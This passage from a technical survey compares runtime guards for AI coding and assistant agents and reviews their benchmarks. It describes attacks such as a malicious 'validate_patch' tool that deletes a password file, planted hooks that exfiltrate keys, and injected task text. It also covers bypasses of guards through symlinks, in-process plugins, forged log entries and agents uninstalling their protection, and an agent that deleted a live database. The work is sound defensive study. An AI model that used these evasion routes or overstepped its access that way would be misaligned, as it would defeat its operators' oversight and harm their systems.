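Other makers publish results that are easier to interpret. *xaidr*, which also runs inside the agent's process, blocked 165 of 281 shell attacks (59%) without any configuration and none of 74 harmless actions, according to its developers. This is also a maker's own test, but it counts blocked actions rather than alerts, and it leaves the product room to improve. *AgentShield Benchmark* compares seven products on 537 cases and subtracts 40 × (false positive rate)^1.3 points for blocking harmless actions. A product that wrongly blocked 36.9% of the harmless cases lost almost 11 points.

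### What technique coverage leaves out

A scenario tests only one or a few of the many forms a technique can take. OASB checks whether a product detects access to credential files such as `.npmrc` and `.netrc`, which are both on ARP's list of sensitive files. PocketOS's agent found its token in a file unrelated to its task. If that file had an ordinary name, a product could pass every credential scenario in OASB and still fail to flag the agent reading that file.

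Technique coverage also doesn't account for how often each technique occurs or how much harm it does. If a product detects nine of ten techniques but the tenth accounts for half of real attacks, its coverage is 90%, yet it detects at most half of the attacks. One of the ten techniques in OASB's results is "defense response", which covers the product's own actions and isn't an attack.

Most OASB scenarios inject events, so they also can't test whether the product would have received those events in real use. An injected description of a suspicious connection always reaches ARP, but a real connection might open and close between two snapshots. Only the 28 scenarios with real operations test this directly. Answering the broader question of how many of an agent's actions cross an enforcement point requires a measure of path coverage, such as the one guardscope provides.

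The evidence on false positives is thin. Even if all 13 scenarios on normal behavior were independent harmless actions, a perfect result would be compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 21%, at 95% confidence. Some of the scenarios test other things, such as whether the product remembers normal behavior after a restart. Web security researchers have long had a better method. *Preventing SQL Injection through Automatic Query Sanitization with ASSIST* (2010) tested its defense on a public set that includes legitimate inputs chosen because they look like attacks. A similar set for agents would include a developer asking for a scan for leaked passwords, or an analyst exporting a database with permission.

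### The AMTSO guidelines

Both examples appear in AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), which set a much higher standard for this kind of test. AMTSO is the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, whose members include security companies and testing labs. It released a draft in June 2026 and, according to AMTSO's *Documents*, adopted and published the guidelines on September 2.

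The draft asks testers to sort each result into one of six outcomes. The product may prevent the harm, detect the attack without preventing it, or miss it. The model may refuse the dangerous request without the product's help, or remark that something looks suspicious while the harmful action goes ahead. If the tester can't tell what happened, the result is inconclusive. When ARP's proxy logs a dangerous tool call and forwards it, OASB can count this as a detection, while AMTSO would record an attack detected but not prevented.

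| Issue | AMTSO's June draft | OASB |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for the product | Prevention, with detection counted separately | Often an alert with the right label |
| Run without the product | The harm should occur when the product is off | Mostly injected events, with no actual harm to compare |
| Source of the scenarios | No vendor should have disproportionate weight | One vendor wrote them all |
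| False positives | Authorized work that resembles an attack, reported separately | Part of a set of 13 scenarios |
| Different designs | Equal protection earns equal credit | 39 scenarios follow ARP's design |

The run without the product keeps testers from crediting a guard for the model's own caution. Under AMTSO's rules, most of Trajectory Labs' scenarios would not be valid tests of auto mode, because recent Claude models resisted them without a guard. AMTSO also recommends repeating the run without the product afterward, in case a model update has changed the result. When outcomes vary between runs, it recommends reporting the full range.

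However, the draft lists asking the user to confirm an action as a form of prevention. A product that only asked for confirmation could therefore score very well under AMTSO's definition, even if users approved most of the dangerous commands, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. AMTSO does tell testers to report approval prompts separately from automatic blocks and to describe whether a prompt gives the user enough information to decide. A stricter test would show the prompts to people and count how many dangerous commands they approve.

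The draft also concentrates on attacks, which it groups by how malicious influence reaches the agent, but the PocketOS incident involved no malicious influence. A product could pass a thorough test based on these guidelines even if it couldn't stop an overeager agent from deleting a database.

Outside testing has begun, though it's too early to compare many products. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) records a test of gateways and firewalls by SecureIQLab. The lab posted its plan publicly, started work in April and published in July, before AMTSO adopted the guidelines. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a separate proposal from China Mobile, sets out 55 measures in a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, but they evaluate the security of agents rather than the products that guard them.

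## AgentBouncer: checking system calls

A tool guard checks the request that starts a tool, and RASP hooks cover the process they run in. Neither can monitor a script that the agent launches as a separate program. But the script must still make a system call to the kernel to have any lasting effect. To delete a file, for example, it can call `unlink` with the file's path. A guard that checks system calls can therefore block the deletion whether it comes from a tool, a script or a script's child process.

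In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) describe an attack that a check on the tool request can miss. An attacker offers a coding agent a tool named `validate_patch`, which correctly checks whether a code change is well formed but also deletes `/etc/gshadow`, the file that holds password hashes for the system's user groups. Nothing in the tool's name, arguments or output reveals the deletion. AgentBouncer, their guard for software engineering agents on Linux, blocked the deletion and let the rest of the tool run, and the agent finished its task.

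### From a system call to a decision

AgentBouncer uses seccomp, a Linux feature that filters a program's system calls. When a tool makes a call that involves files, the network or other programs, the kernel pauses the tool and passes the call to AgentBouncer, which runs as a separate process. AgentBouncer then has the kernel carry out the call or return an error. The Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* warns against using this mechanism to enforce security policy, because a call's arguments can change after the check but before the kernel carries out the call. Joos and Pradel don't list this among AgentBouncer's limitations.

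AgentBouncer reduces each call to an operation, a target and, for files, whether the access reads or writes. It then looks for a decision in four places, and the first match settles the matter:

1. An earlier decision by its language model on the same request during this task
2. A preset profile of 60 rules
3. A permission for a whole folder that the model granted earlier in the task
4. The language model itself

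Each of the 60 preset rules allows an action, such as running programs in `/bin` or reading shared libraries. Joos and Pradel based the rules on their assumptions about what to trust, the usual layout of Unix systems, and the calls they observed while running a coding agent. They left out rules against known attack targets to avoid tuning the guard to their own test.

The model receives the user's task, the tool call, the tool's description and the agent's stated reason for the call. It judges whether the access is necessary and whether it is safe. It should deny any unsafe access, even a necessary one, and require more confidence that an access is safe when the access seems less necessary. For example, the agent may add a line to `~/.bashrc`, the shell's startup file, if the user asked it to change where the shell looks for programs, but not if the user asked for an edit to a README.

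The policy grows during a task because AgentBouncer saves the model's decisions, and the model can extend a permission to a whole folder. Progent applies a policy change automatically only if a solver proves that it grants nothing new, but AgentBouncer has no such check. In one test, the model let a search command read a file about the computer's processors, then extended the permission to all of `/sys`, where Linux exposes kernel and device settings. A malicious tool later read a different kernel setting without review. These permissions expire when the task ends.

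When AgentBouncer denies a call, the tool gets an ordinary permission error and keeps running. Once the tool finishes, AgentBouncer adds a note about the model's denials to the tool's output so that the agent can tell why a call failed. This is much less disruptive than killing the process, which is the strongest response available in ARP.

Network connections are harder to check because the system call contains only a numeric address and a port, and the traffic is usually encrypted. Downloading a package can therefore look the same as stealing a file. AgentBouncer forces outside traffic through a proxy that decrypts web requests, then checks each request's address and contents in the same four places.

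### A test suite, one call at a time

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent runs the project's tests with `pytest`. An attacker has hidden code in the repository that runs along with the tests. A command guard receives only the `pytest` command, which looks harmless. AgentBouncer receives the long stream of system calls made while the command runs. The table combines several cases that Joos and Pradel describe.

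| Operation | What decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start a program from `/bin` | Preset profile | Allowed |
| Read shared libraries | Preset profile | Allowed |
| Write a file to pytest's temporary folder | Language model | Allowed for the whole folder |
| Write more files there | Folder permission | Allowed |
| Read a security configuration file in `/etc` | Language model | Usually allowed |
| Send that file to an unfamiliar host | Language model | Denied |

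The last decision is fairly easy because fixing a bug rarely requires sending system files to unknown recipients. It is harder to judge a system call from a test that deletes `data/app.db`. The call contains the path but doesn't show whether the file is a copy the test just made or the developer's only database. To judge the deletion, a guard needs the user's request and the purpose of the test, which aren't in the system call.

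AgentBouncer gets the user's request from the harness. It has much less information about the tool's purpose, since it gets the command and the agent's reason for running it but not the test's code. The model's instructions also favor access to project files, so the model might well allow the deletion. Auto mode has a similar gap for file edits inside the project.

A dishonest description can still be useful. `validate_patch` is described only as checking a patch, so its attempt to delete a password file looks out of place.

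### Results on 340 attacks

Joos and Pradel started with 17 types of attack from RedCode-Exec, one of the sources for CARE's test, and wrote five variations of each. They delivered each of the 85 attacks in four ways: as a command injected into the task description, through a malicious tool, through a planted script that the task description told the agent to run, and through code in the repository that ran when the agent tested or imported the project. The agent, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, was trying to fix a real bug from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that checks each fix with tests the agent can't see.

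| Guard | What it checks | Attack success | Bugs fixed, no attack | Harmless tool calls that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.4% | 71.5% | n/a |
| AgentSpec | Tool calls, using fixed rules | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | The initial prompt | 84.1% | 75.3% | n/a |
| Llama Guard 4 | Tool calls | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
| Drift | Tool calls, compared with a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% | 1.0% |
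| AgentSentinel | System events, after they occur | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls, before they occur | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.25% |

Nearly every attack succeeded without a guard, so these results reflect the guards rather than the model's own caution. Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier, stopped almost as many attacks as AgentBouncer when it checked tool calls, but it blocked so much that the agent could fix hardly any bugs. The better guards differed too little in bugs fixed to be ranked on that measure. The agent fixed 62 of 85 bugs with AgentBouncer and 65 with AgentSentinel.

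The benefit of checking system calls is clearest with malicious tools, which succeeded every time against Drift and 89% of the time against AgentSpec, but 7% of the time against AgentBouncer. Timing also matters. AgentSentinel kills a process after detecting a harmful event, and in 24 attacks the full damage was already done by then.

The 340 attacks are all variations on 17 types, so the test is smaller than it looks. No attack succeeded in 11 of those types. Most of the 36 successes were steps that might be harmless by themselves, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. The more serious successes included five of 20 attempts to write malicious code to `~/.bashrc`, which worked because the model receives the file's path but not what the tool writes to it.

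Attacks that put text in the task description succeeded 14.1% of the time, twice the rate of other attacks. AgentBouncer's model treats the description as what the user wants, so an attacker who can add to it can make a harmful step look necessary. The model also reads the agent's explanations, which Anthropic withholds from auto mode's classifier because they can be misleading.

None of these tests involved an overeager agent. AgentBouncer's proxy could have checked the PocketOS request, but its model would still have had to identify the storage as live.

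### Noise and missing context

The usual objection to checking system calls is that there are too many and each one means very little. In tests without attacks, AgentBouncer made 28,167 decisions per task. Joos and Pradel estimate that sending all these decisions to the language model would have taken 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task.

Most calls, however, are routine. The preset profile settled 96.7% of all calls, and remembered decisions and folder permissions settled nearly all the rest. The model had to decide only 7.8 calls per task, which together cost less than half a cent. The average task still took 108 seconds instead of 60. The model accounted for about 25 of the 48 extra seconds, and pausing so many calls presumably accounted for much of the rest. AgentSentinel, which consulted a model 64 times per task, added about 4.5 times as much delay.

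Many wrong decisions also do no harm. AgentBouncer wrongly denied at least one system call in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but few of those tool calls failed. During the attack tests, 79% of the tool calls with wrong denials tried to open `/etc/passwd`. Programs such as `ls` use this file to look up usernames and show a number instead if they can't open it.

This answers the complaint about noise better than the one about meaning. When Joos and Pradel removed the model and blocked every call outside the preset profile, no attack succeeded, but the agent fixed only 8.2% of the bugs. AgentBouncer therefore depends on its model for nearly all of its usefulness, but the model also allowed every attack that got through. An agent doing a different kind of work would probably make more calls outside the profile, which would add delay and give the model more chances to be wrong.

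### ActPlane: project rules in the kernel

ActPlane makes its decisions inside the kernel using eBPF, which avoids the pause for an outside process. *eBPF Documentation* explains that eBPF runs small programs in the Linux kernel when a chosen event occurs, such as a system call. The kernel first checks that each program will finish and won't access memory it shouldn't. Loading a program normally requires special privileges, so an ordinary agent can't add its own. *Agent-Warden* (2026) uses eBPF to track how an agent's processes and files affect one another, while ActPlane uses it to enforce rules.

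Many of these rules come from a project's own instructions. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined instruction files from 64 software projects and found 1,361 rules for agents. ActPlane can in principle enforce 45% of them. Most of the others concern the contents of files, which it doesn't inspect, or matters such as writing style. Some rules depend on earlier events. For example, a project may require agents to run the tests before committing code, which a guard can't check by looking at the commit alone. ActPlane can record whether the tests have passed since the last edit and block the commit if they haven't.

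ActPlane tracks data by attaching labels to processes and files. A process that reads a file of passwords gets that file's label and passes it on to anything it writes. A rule can then block any labeled process from connecting to the network.

Agents write many of ActPlane's rules because they can find out which command runs a project's tests. A compromised agent could write useless rules, so ActPlane also accepts rules before the agent starts. The agent can add to those rules but can't weaken them. ActPlane can block an operation, kill the process or just notify the agent, and it reports which rule applied.

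ActPlane's explanations mattered as much as its detection. Zheng and colleagues tested it on 114 simulated sessions in which an agent broke a project rule, often through a script. The agent corrected itself in 86 sessions with ActPlane, compared with 38 to 44 under three guards that check only tool calls. Without the explanations, ActPlane detected nearly as many violations, but the agent corrected itself in only 27 sessions. ActPlane also interfered wrongly in 18 of 76 harmless sessions, mostly because the rules were too broad.

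In a separate test of 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, ActPlane reduced the number with unsafe outcomes from 106 to 28. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. It slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9%, compared with 79% for AgentBouncer, though the two tests used different workloads.

ActPlane is this fast because it doesn't judge actions case by case. Its rule writers have to anticipate what matters, and a rule about one program doesn't cover another program that does the same thing. Some of the 28 failures involved changes to data inside a separate service, where ActPlane has no hooks. Guardscope measures how many of an agent's actions ActPlane covers in practice.

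### Kairos: holding an action until its consequences are clearer

ActPlane and AgentBouncer have to judge an operation as it occurs, but sometimes the evidence comes later. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that follows an online setup guide and installs a pre-commit hook, a script that runs before each code commit. Many legitimate projects use such hooks. This one tries to send the user's private key to an attacker, but the agent's first action is just to write a file.

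Kairos can postpone the decision. It runs the agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and checks changes to the project folder and network requests as they leave. A policy lists the sources the operator trusts, the sensitive data and who may receive it. Kairos releases an action if its recipient or destination comes from a trusted source and the policy allows its data to go there. It refuses anything that a rule forbids and holds the rest.

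A held action can still be committed or undone, like a database transaction. Kairos makes held file changes in a temporary copy that only the agent can use. It doesn't send a held request, but gives the agent a stand-in response so that it can continue. In the example, the agent then commits some code, the hook runs, and Kairos stops the hook from sending the key. A language model then reviews the whole sequence and discards the hook. If the model had approved the hook, Kairos would have copied it into the real project.

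This only works for actions that can wait. When an agent requests a web page, it needs the actual contents, so Kairos has to decide whether to allow the request before sending it. Stand-in responses can also mislead the agent, and later steps may depend on something that never happened.

Hempel and colleagues report that Kairos reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 47.0% to 2.7% with GPT-4.1, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, where utility fell sharply with Progent, utility with Kairos was 51.7% when there were no attacks, close to the level with no guard. Under attack, utility fell from 55.5% to 37.1%, largely because Kairos held actions that later steps needed.

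These results don't show that Kairos works as well on low-level events. The benchmarks simulate their tools, so Kairos had no virtual machine to monitor. The researchers instead connected its decision-making to the simulated tools, which gave it the name and arguments of every tool call. In actual use, it would have only file paths, network requests and their contents. Hempel and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can express fewer rules with this information, which leaves more decisions to the model.

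Kairos also doesn't check what happens entirely inside the virtual machine. If `validate_patch` deleted the password file there, Kairos wouldn't block it, but the user's own system would be unharmed.

### Prempti: Falco's rules applied to tool calls

Prempti addresses the problem of meaning by applying its rules to an agent's tool calls instead of system calls. It comes from Falco, an open-source security project that can monitor system calls through the kernel. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, says the project has long applied detection rules to servers and containers. Grasso's *Introducing Prempti* announced it in May 2026 as an experimental project for Claude Code.

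Before each tool call runs, a hook sends it to Falco. Rules can refer to the tool's name, the command or file path, and the agent's current folder. Falco allows the call, denies it with an explanation, or asks the user. The default rules deny access to SSH keys and cloud credentials and ask about some files outside the project. Users can start in a mode that only records what the rules would have done, which helps them find false positives before blocking anything.

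This makes Prempti much easier to adopt than the other three. It works on macOS and Windows as well as Linux, and it doesn't need administrator access or kernel changes. Its rules are easy to read, since "ask before editing this file" corresponds directly to a tool and a path. But its rules for shell commands match text, so they share the weaknesses of the pattern lists that CARE was designed to improve on. Grasso gives no error rates.

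Prempti also can't check what a program does after it starts. If an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti receives the two commands but none of the program's system calls. Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents* recommends running Falco's eBPF monitoring alongside Prempti on Linux to fill this gap.

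## OpenClaw PRISM: tool guards, command guards and self-protection combined

*OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes PRISM as a security layer for OpenClaw that doesn't require changes to OpenClaw's code. PRISM checks tool calls and shell commands, runs hooks inside the agent's process, scans the text that tools return, and adds up suspicious signals over a session. It combines more guards than the setup Falco recommends, which runs Prempti alongside Falco's kernel monitoring.

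### What OpenClaw exposes

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and instruct through chat apps such as Telegram, WhatsApp and Discord. Its central program, called the gateway, runs continuously and receives messages, builds the model's context, runs tool calls and sends replies. This gateway is different from the gateways that guard tool servers. An owner can text the agent from a phone, and the agent can run commands or edit files on a computer at home.

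According to OpenClaw's *Security*, a standard installation accepts connections only from its own machine, and most chat channels answer a stranger with a pairing code instead of passing the message to the agent. People who get past this point face fewer limits. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* explains that everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use tools, and that by default commands run on the owner's machine without approval prompts. It describes most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

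In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (April 2026) measured how often that happens. They tested OpenClaw and five commercial versions of it with 205 attack samples in 13 categories. Against ArkClaw, a cloud version from Volcano Engine, 61 samples succeeded (29.76%). The overall success rate for the six products ranged from 16% to 55%, with larger differences between categories. The table gives the rates for OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4 mini in six of the categories.

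| Attack category | Samples | OpenClaw | ArkClaw | QClaw (Tencent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery (exploring the machine and its network) | 29 | 55.2% | 75.9% | 82.8% |
| Execution of malicious code | 12 | 0% | 58.3% | 33.3% |
| Credential access | 14 | 0% | 21.4% | 85.7% |
| Sending data out | 15 | 0% | 13.3% | 80.0% |
| Persistence (keeping access for later) | 20 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Preparing attack resources | 14 | 0% | 0% | 57.1% |

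The high rates for discovery are hard to interpret because administrators also list network connections and running programs, so an agent that does this on request may be doing its job. Discovery and the related category of reconnaissance account for 29 of the 61 successes against ArkClaw. Wang and colleagues didn't include harmless requests, so their results don't show whether the products with low rates also refuse legitimate work.

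The study offers good evidence that the software around the model matters. With the same model, Kimi K2.5, 50 samples succeeded against OpenClaw and 84 against KimiClaw, the version from the model's developer, Moonshot AI. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to KimiClaw's more permissive handling of tools and long chains of actions. PRISM tries to control this part of an agent.

### Ten points from incoming message to startup

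PRISM's main component is a plugin that runs inside the OpenClaw gateway and uses ten hooks. Four services run as separate processes: a scanner, a proxy that checks tool calls, a file monitor, and a dashboard for operators. An operator can start with the plugin alone and add the services later.

| Point in OpenClaw | What PRISM does |
|---|---|
| A message arrives | Scans the text and adds any risk to the conversation |
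| OpenClaw builds the prompt | Scans the prompt and adds a warning for the model if the session's risk is high enough |
| Before a tool call | Checks the tool, command, file path and destination, and can block the call |
| After a tool call | Scans results from selected tools and adds any risk to the session |
| Before saving a tool result | Removes suspicious content |
| Before saving a message | Checks for suspicious text that earlier steps missed |
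| Before sending a message | Looks for secrets, and blocks the message if the conversation's risk is too high |
| Before starting a sub-agent, a second agent that takes on part of the work | Blocks it if the session's risk is very high |
| When a session ends | Clears the session's risk |
| When the gateway starts | Restores saved risk scores |

Only the check before a tool call can stop the tool from acting. The checks on tool results can keep an injection out of the model's later context, but they cannot undo what the tool did.

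The hook also determines what happens when a check fails. According to OpenClaw's *Hook reference*, OpenClaw blocks a tool call if the check before it crashes or takes longer than 15 seconds. If a check on an outgoing message fails, OpenClaw logs the error and skips the check. A fault in PRISM could therefore stop the agent from using tools but still let it send a password to a stranger.

PRISM doesn't modify OpenClaw's code, so operators can upgrade OpenClaw without merging in security changes each time. But PRISM depends on hooks that OpenClaw's developers can change. For example, the hooks that OpenClaw now documents for sub-agent launches can only observe them, so a guard has to block a launch earlier, when the agent calls the tool that starts the sub-agent. Knostic, which makes a competing guard called OpenClaw Shield, acknowledges in *Why We Built OpenClaw Shield* that the guard's tool-blocking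 layer did nothing on the OpenClaw version current at the time.

### Commands, files, destinations and secrets

Before a shell command runs, PRISM checks the program against a list of allowed programs and the command against a list of dangerous patterns. It also rejects special shell characters, such as those that join commands, and forms such as `bash -c` and `python -c`, which run code supplied as text.

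These rules use the broad reading that Joshi recommends for refusing commands. CARE tries to determine what a nested command does, while PRISM refuses it. This makes PRISM much harder to bypass with an elaborate command, but it also blocks a lot of ordinary work. For example, an agent would break the rule if it counted the files in a folder by passing a list from one program to another. That may be acceptable for an assistant that mostly answers messages, but a coding agent would break the rule constantly.

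PRISM keeps a list of protected file paths, to which operators can add exceptions. It puts each path into a standard form before comparing it with the list, but unlike CARE, it doesn't follow symbolic links, which give a file a second name. Li therefore says that the path rules are no substitute for a sandbox. Wang and colleagues found that symbolic links could expose files outside the workspace in both OpenClaw and ArkClaw.

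The network rules block connections to private addresses, where a company's internal services usually are, and sort public domains into tiers that are treated differently. A separate filter searches outgoing messages for known credential formats, such as the standard opening characters of an API key. The rules check where data is going and the filter checks what it contains, so one may catch a leak that the other misses. The filter will probably miss an ordinary password, which has no recognizable format.

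The optional proxy applies a stricter policy to the tool calls that operators route through it. It checks whether the caller may use the tool and whether the session belongs to that caller, then looks for dangerous commands.

### Simple rules first, then a model

PRISM scans text for signs of prompt injection in two stages. It first reverses some common methods of hiding an injection, such as adding invisible characters or encoding letters. It then applies weighted rules for phrases meant to make the model ignore its instructions, reveal its system prompt or hand over credentials. The scan takes a fraction of a millisecond, so PRISM can run it at several of the ten points.

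The second stage applies only to results from selected tools that the first stage flags as suspicious. The plugin sends the text to the scanner, which applies the rules again. If the score is very high, the scanner immediately classifies the text as malicious. Otherwise, it can query a language model running on the same machine and combine the model's output with the score. If the model is unavailable, the scanner uses the rules alone. If the scanner is unavailable, the plugin adds a fixed amount of risk to the session and continues.

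The model therefore judges only texts with middling scores. It can't catch an injection whose wording gets a low score from the rules, because it never receives the text. It also can't clear harmless text that gets a very high score. In one test that used prepared model answers, the scanner misclassified four harmless texts for this reason, including training material that quoted attacks. Claude Code's auto mode avoids the second problem by sending everything its first stage flags to a slower stage.

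The agent might also make its next call before PRISM adds the risk from the last result. OpenClaw doesn't always wait for hooks that run after a tool call, and the model can take more than ten seconds.

### How risk builds up and expires

Some attacks produce several weak signals but no strong one. PRISM adds these signals to a risk score, and each signal expires after a set time. It keeps separate scores for conversations and sessions so that a suspicious message from one person doesn't restrict an unrelated session on the same chat channel.

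If each signal expires separately, the score at time *t* is

R(t) = sum of the points for every signal less than L minutes old,

where L is the lifetime. As the score rises, PRISM first warns the model, then blocks high-risk tools, and finally blocks new sub-agents.

Li doesn't give the points or thresholds, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose signals last 60 minutes, and PRISM warns the model at 30 points, blocks high-risk tools at 50 and blocks sub-agents at 75.

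| Time | Event | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A web page contains a suspicious phrase (+20) | 20 | None |
| 10:20 | A second page contains another (+20) | 40 | Warning |
| 10:40 | The scanner classifies a tool result as malicious (+40) | 80 | Warning, no high-risk tools, no sub-agents |
| 11:00 | The first signal expires | 60 | Warning, no high-risk tools |
| 11:20 | The second expires | 40 | Warning |
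| 11:40 | The third expires | 0 | None |

A short lifetime lets old signals expire before a slow attack can trigger a response, a limitation that Li acknowledges, while a long one lets false alarms accumulate. Suppose the agent reads 100 harmless pages in an hour and the rules wrongly flag 2% of pages, adding 20 points each time. Three false alarms are enough to block high-risk tools. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least three is about one in three.

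The score also measures only signs of an attack. PocketOS's agent apparently read nothing malicious before it deleted the database, so its risk score would probably have stayed at zero. PRISM could have stopped that deletion only through its fixed rules, for example if the operator had blocked the program the agent used or connections to Railway.

### Protecting the guard and its records

The risk of an agent changing its guard's settings is especially serious in OpenClaw, where the trust model treats anyone who can edit the configuration folder as a trusted operator. An agent with an unrestricted shell can often edit that folder.

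PRISM can put control files on its list of protected paths and block tool calls that would change them. A script started by a permitted command could still edit one of these files without making another tool call. For such cases, PRISM has a file monitor that watches selected control files, but it reports changes only after they happen.

PRISM also keeps a log designed to reveal tampering. Each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, which is a short fingerprint computed from its data. If someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one recorded in entry 41. An attacker could try to repair the chain by recomputing every later hash, so PRISM gives each entry an HMAC, a code that requires a secret key to compute. Deleting the newest entries would leave a shorter chain that still matches. PRISM's periodic checkpoints, called anchors, can help reveal this, as long as the attacker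 can't remove them too.

Checking a log of 200 entries and its anchors took about five milliseconds on average. The check can show that someone changed the record, but it can't restore lost entries. PRISM also keeps enforcing its rules when part of the logging fails, so the record may have gaps.

Operators also need a legitimate way to change the policy, because people are likely to turn off a guard whose false positives are hard to fix. PRISM's dashboard tracks revisions and lets operators preview an exception before applying it, and a command-line tool can simulate a policy without a running agent. The proxy loads a new policy in under a millisecond without restarting.

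### If an attacker controls the gateway process

None of these protections can be relied on if an attacker gets code running inside the OpenClaw gateway. OpenClaw's *Plugin hooks* describes hooks as in-process extension points, so PRISM's plugin runs in the same process as the software it guards and other plugins. A malicious plugin might disable PRISM's hooks, or make system calls directly, without a tool call for PRISM to check. OpenClaw's developers expect operators to trust the plugins they install, and OpenClaw's post on security reports lists "plugins execute code" among the complaints it considers false positives.

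The log would be at risk as well. PRISM's plugin writes log entries, so the process presumably has access to the HMAC key. An attacker with that key could write false entries that pass the check.

PRISM's other services might keep running, but an attacker who can act directly on the machine can bypass the proxy. Only limits outside the process remain, such as a sandbox, a network firewall, credentials with narrow permissions, and copies of the log on another machine. Li does not intend PRISM to handle a full compromise of the host and recommends using it with this kind of isolation.

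PRISM also only partly meets Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyze completely. The plugin and the library it shares with the other components have only about 1,450 lines of code, which one person could read. But any code in the same process could interfere with the plugin, so a complete analysis would have to include the OpenClaw gateway and every other plugin.

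### What each layer contributes

Li wrote 110 test cases by hand and used 80 of them (44 attacks and 36 harmless cases) to compare five configurations. The scanner used Qwen3 8B, a small model running locally. The last column gives the delay that 95% of cases stayed within.

| Configuration | Attacks blocked (of 44) | Harmless cases blocked (of 36) | Median delay | 95% within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
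| No PRISM | 0 | 0 | 0.002 ms | 0.007 ms |
| Text rules only | 18 | 8 | 0.005 ms | 0.05 ms |
| Plugin | 20 | 7 | 0.08 ms | 0.6 ms |
| Plugin and scanner | 24 | 5 | 0.2 ms | 12.5 s |
| Full PRISM | 42 | 5 | 1.8 ms | 15.8 s |

Full PRISM blocked 42 of the attacks, or 95.5%. Most of the final increase, from 24 blocked attacks to 42, reflects how Li built the test. Eighteen of the attacks violate tool policy, such as a call from an unauthorized user or a request for a forbidden tool, and only the proxy handles them. Like Aegis's suite of 48 attacks, these cases mostly check for bugs. The proxy would have appeared to contribute less if the test had included fewer such cases.

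The overall false positive rate of 13.9% understates the rate for the plugin's hooks. All five false positives came from the 21 harmless cases that test those hooks, a rate of 24%. The proxy allowed all 15 of the harmless tool requests written for it.

The scanner's language model added little for the time it took. Full PRISM decided 73 of the 80 cases correctly with the model and 71 without it. The median delay stayed low because most cases never reached the model, but a person waiting for a reply would notice the delay in those that did. A faster model would shorten that delay but wouldn't help with texts that the rules never send to it.

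The gains may be small partly because the plugin and scanner use the same library of text rules. Two guards that each miss 30% of attacks would together miss only 9% if their errors were independent, but still 30% if they missed the same attacks. Layers are more likely to help when they use different information, as the proxy does when it checks who is making a call. Guardscope can help answer the separate question of whether the layers also widen path coverage.

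Li calls these results preliminary. The test harness ran PRISM's components on prepared sequences of events, without a complete agent working through real tasks. Li planned to remove the risk score, secret filter and file monitor one at a time but hasn't reported results, so their individual contributions haven't been measured yet. The test also left out attackers who adapt to PRISM. Operators also have to keep the lists of programs, paths, domains and secret formats current, because an outdated list weakens the parts of PRISM that did best in this test.

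### ClawKeeper's three layers

PRISM adds separate services to a plugin, but it still makes most of its decisions inside the OpenClaw gateway. *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a second agent solely to supervise the first.

ClawKeeper's first layer is a set of skills, written instructions that OpenClaw adds to the model's context. The model may ignore these instructions. The second layer is a plugin that looks for unsafe settings, logs the agent's activity and scans the logs for signs of attack. It also stores hashes of three control files, including OpenClaw's main configuration and the agent's standing instructions, and flags unauthorized changes to them.

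A skill or plugin is easy to remove, and Liu and colleagues warn that a single malicious instruction could lead the agent to uninstall its own protection. Their third layer, the Watcher, is therefore a separate copy of OpenClaw. It receives the conversation and tool calls as the agent works, and can make the agent stop or ask the user for confirmation. In one example, it paused an agent that had made too many tool calls in a single turn. In another, it ended a run in which the user had told the agent to keep retrying a command that lacked permission.

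The Watcher is harder to disable because the first agent can't uninstall it. But it still depends on that agent. A plugin inside the first agent supplies the Watcher's information, and the first agent has to carry out the Watcher's order to pause. An attacker who controls the first agent's process could cut off the reports or ignore the order. The Watcher is also a language model that reads the session's contents, so any instructions injected there could influence it. Anthropic withholds tool results from auto mode's classifier to avoid this risk.

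Operators can run the Watcher on the agent's machine, which roughly doubles the computing load, or on a remote server that supervises many agents. The remote version requires sending session data off the machine.

Liu and colleagues tested ClawKeeper on seven categories of attack, with 20 cases in each, using GLM-5 as the agent's model. Two people reviewed each run and counted a defense as successful if it blocked the threat without harming legitimate functions. The researchers also tested seven other open-source guards, each only in the categories it supports.

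| Category | ClawKeeper | Best other guard | Other guards tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 90% | 65% | 3 |
| Leaks of credentials and sensitive data | 85% | 70% | 3 |
| Privilege escalation and tampering | 85% | 60% | 2 |
| Dangerous commands | 90% | 45% | 1 |
| Changes to configuration files | 90% | 65% | 2 |
| Unsafe settings and other vulnerabilities | 85% | 65% | 3 |
| Malicious skills | 90% | 60% | 2 |

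ClawKeeper did better in every category, and none of the other guards covered more than three. But its developers chose the categories, which closely match the functions they built into it. Although they drew on OWASP's work and on the threats that existing guards address, their choice gives broad coverage more weight than another tester might.

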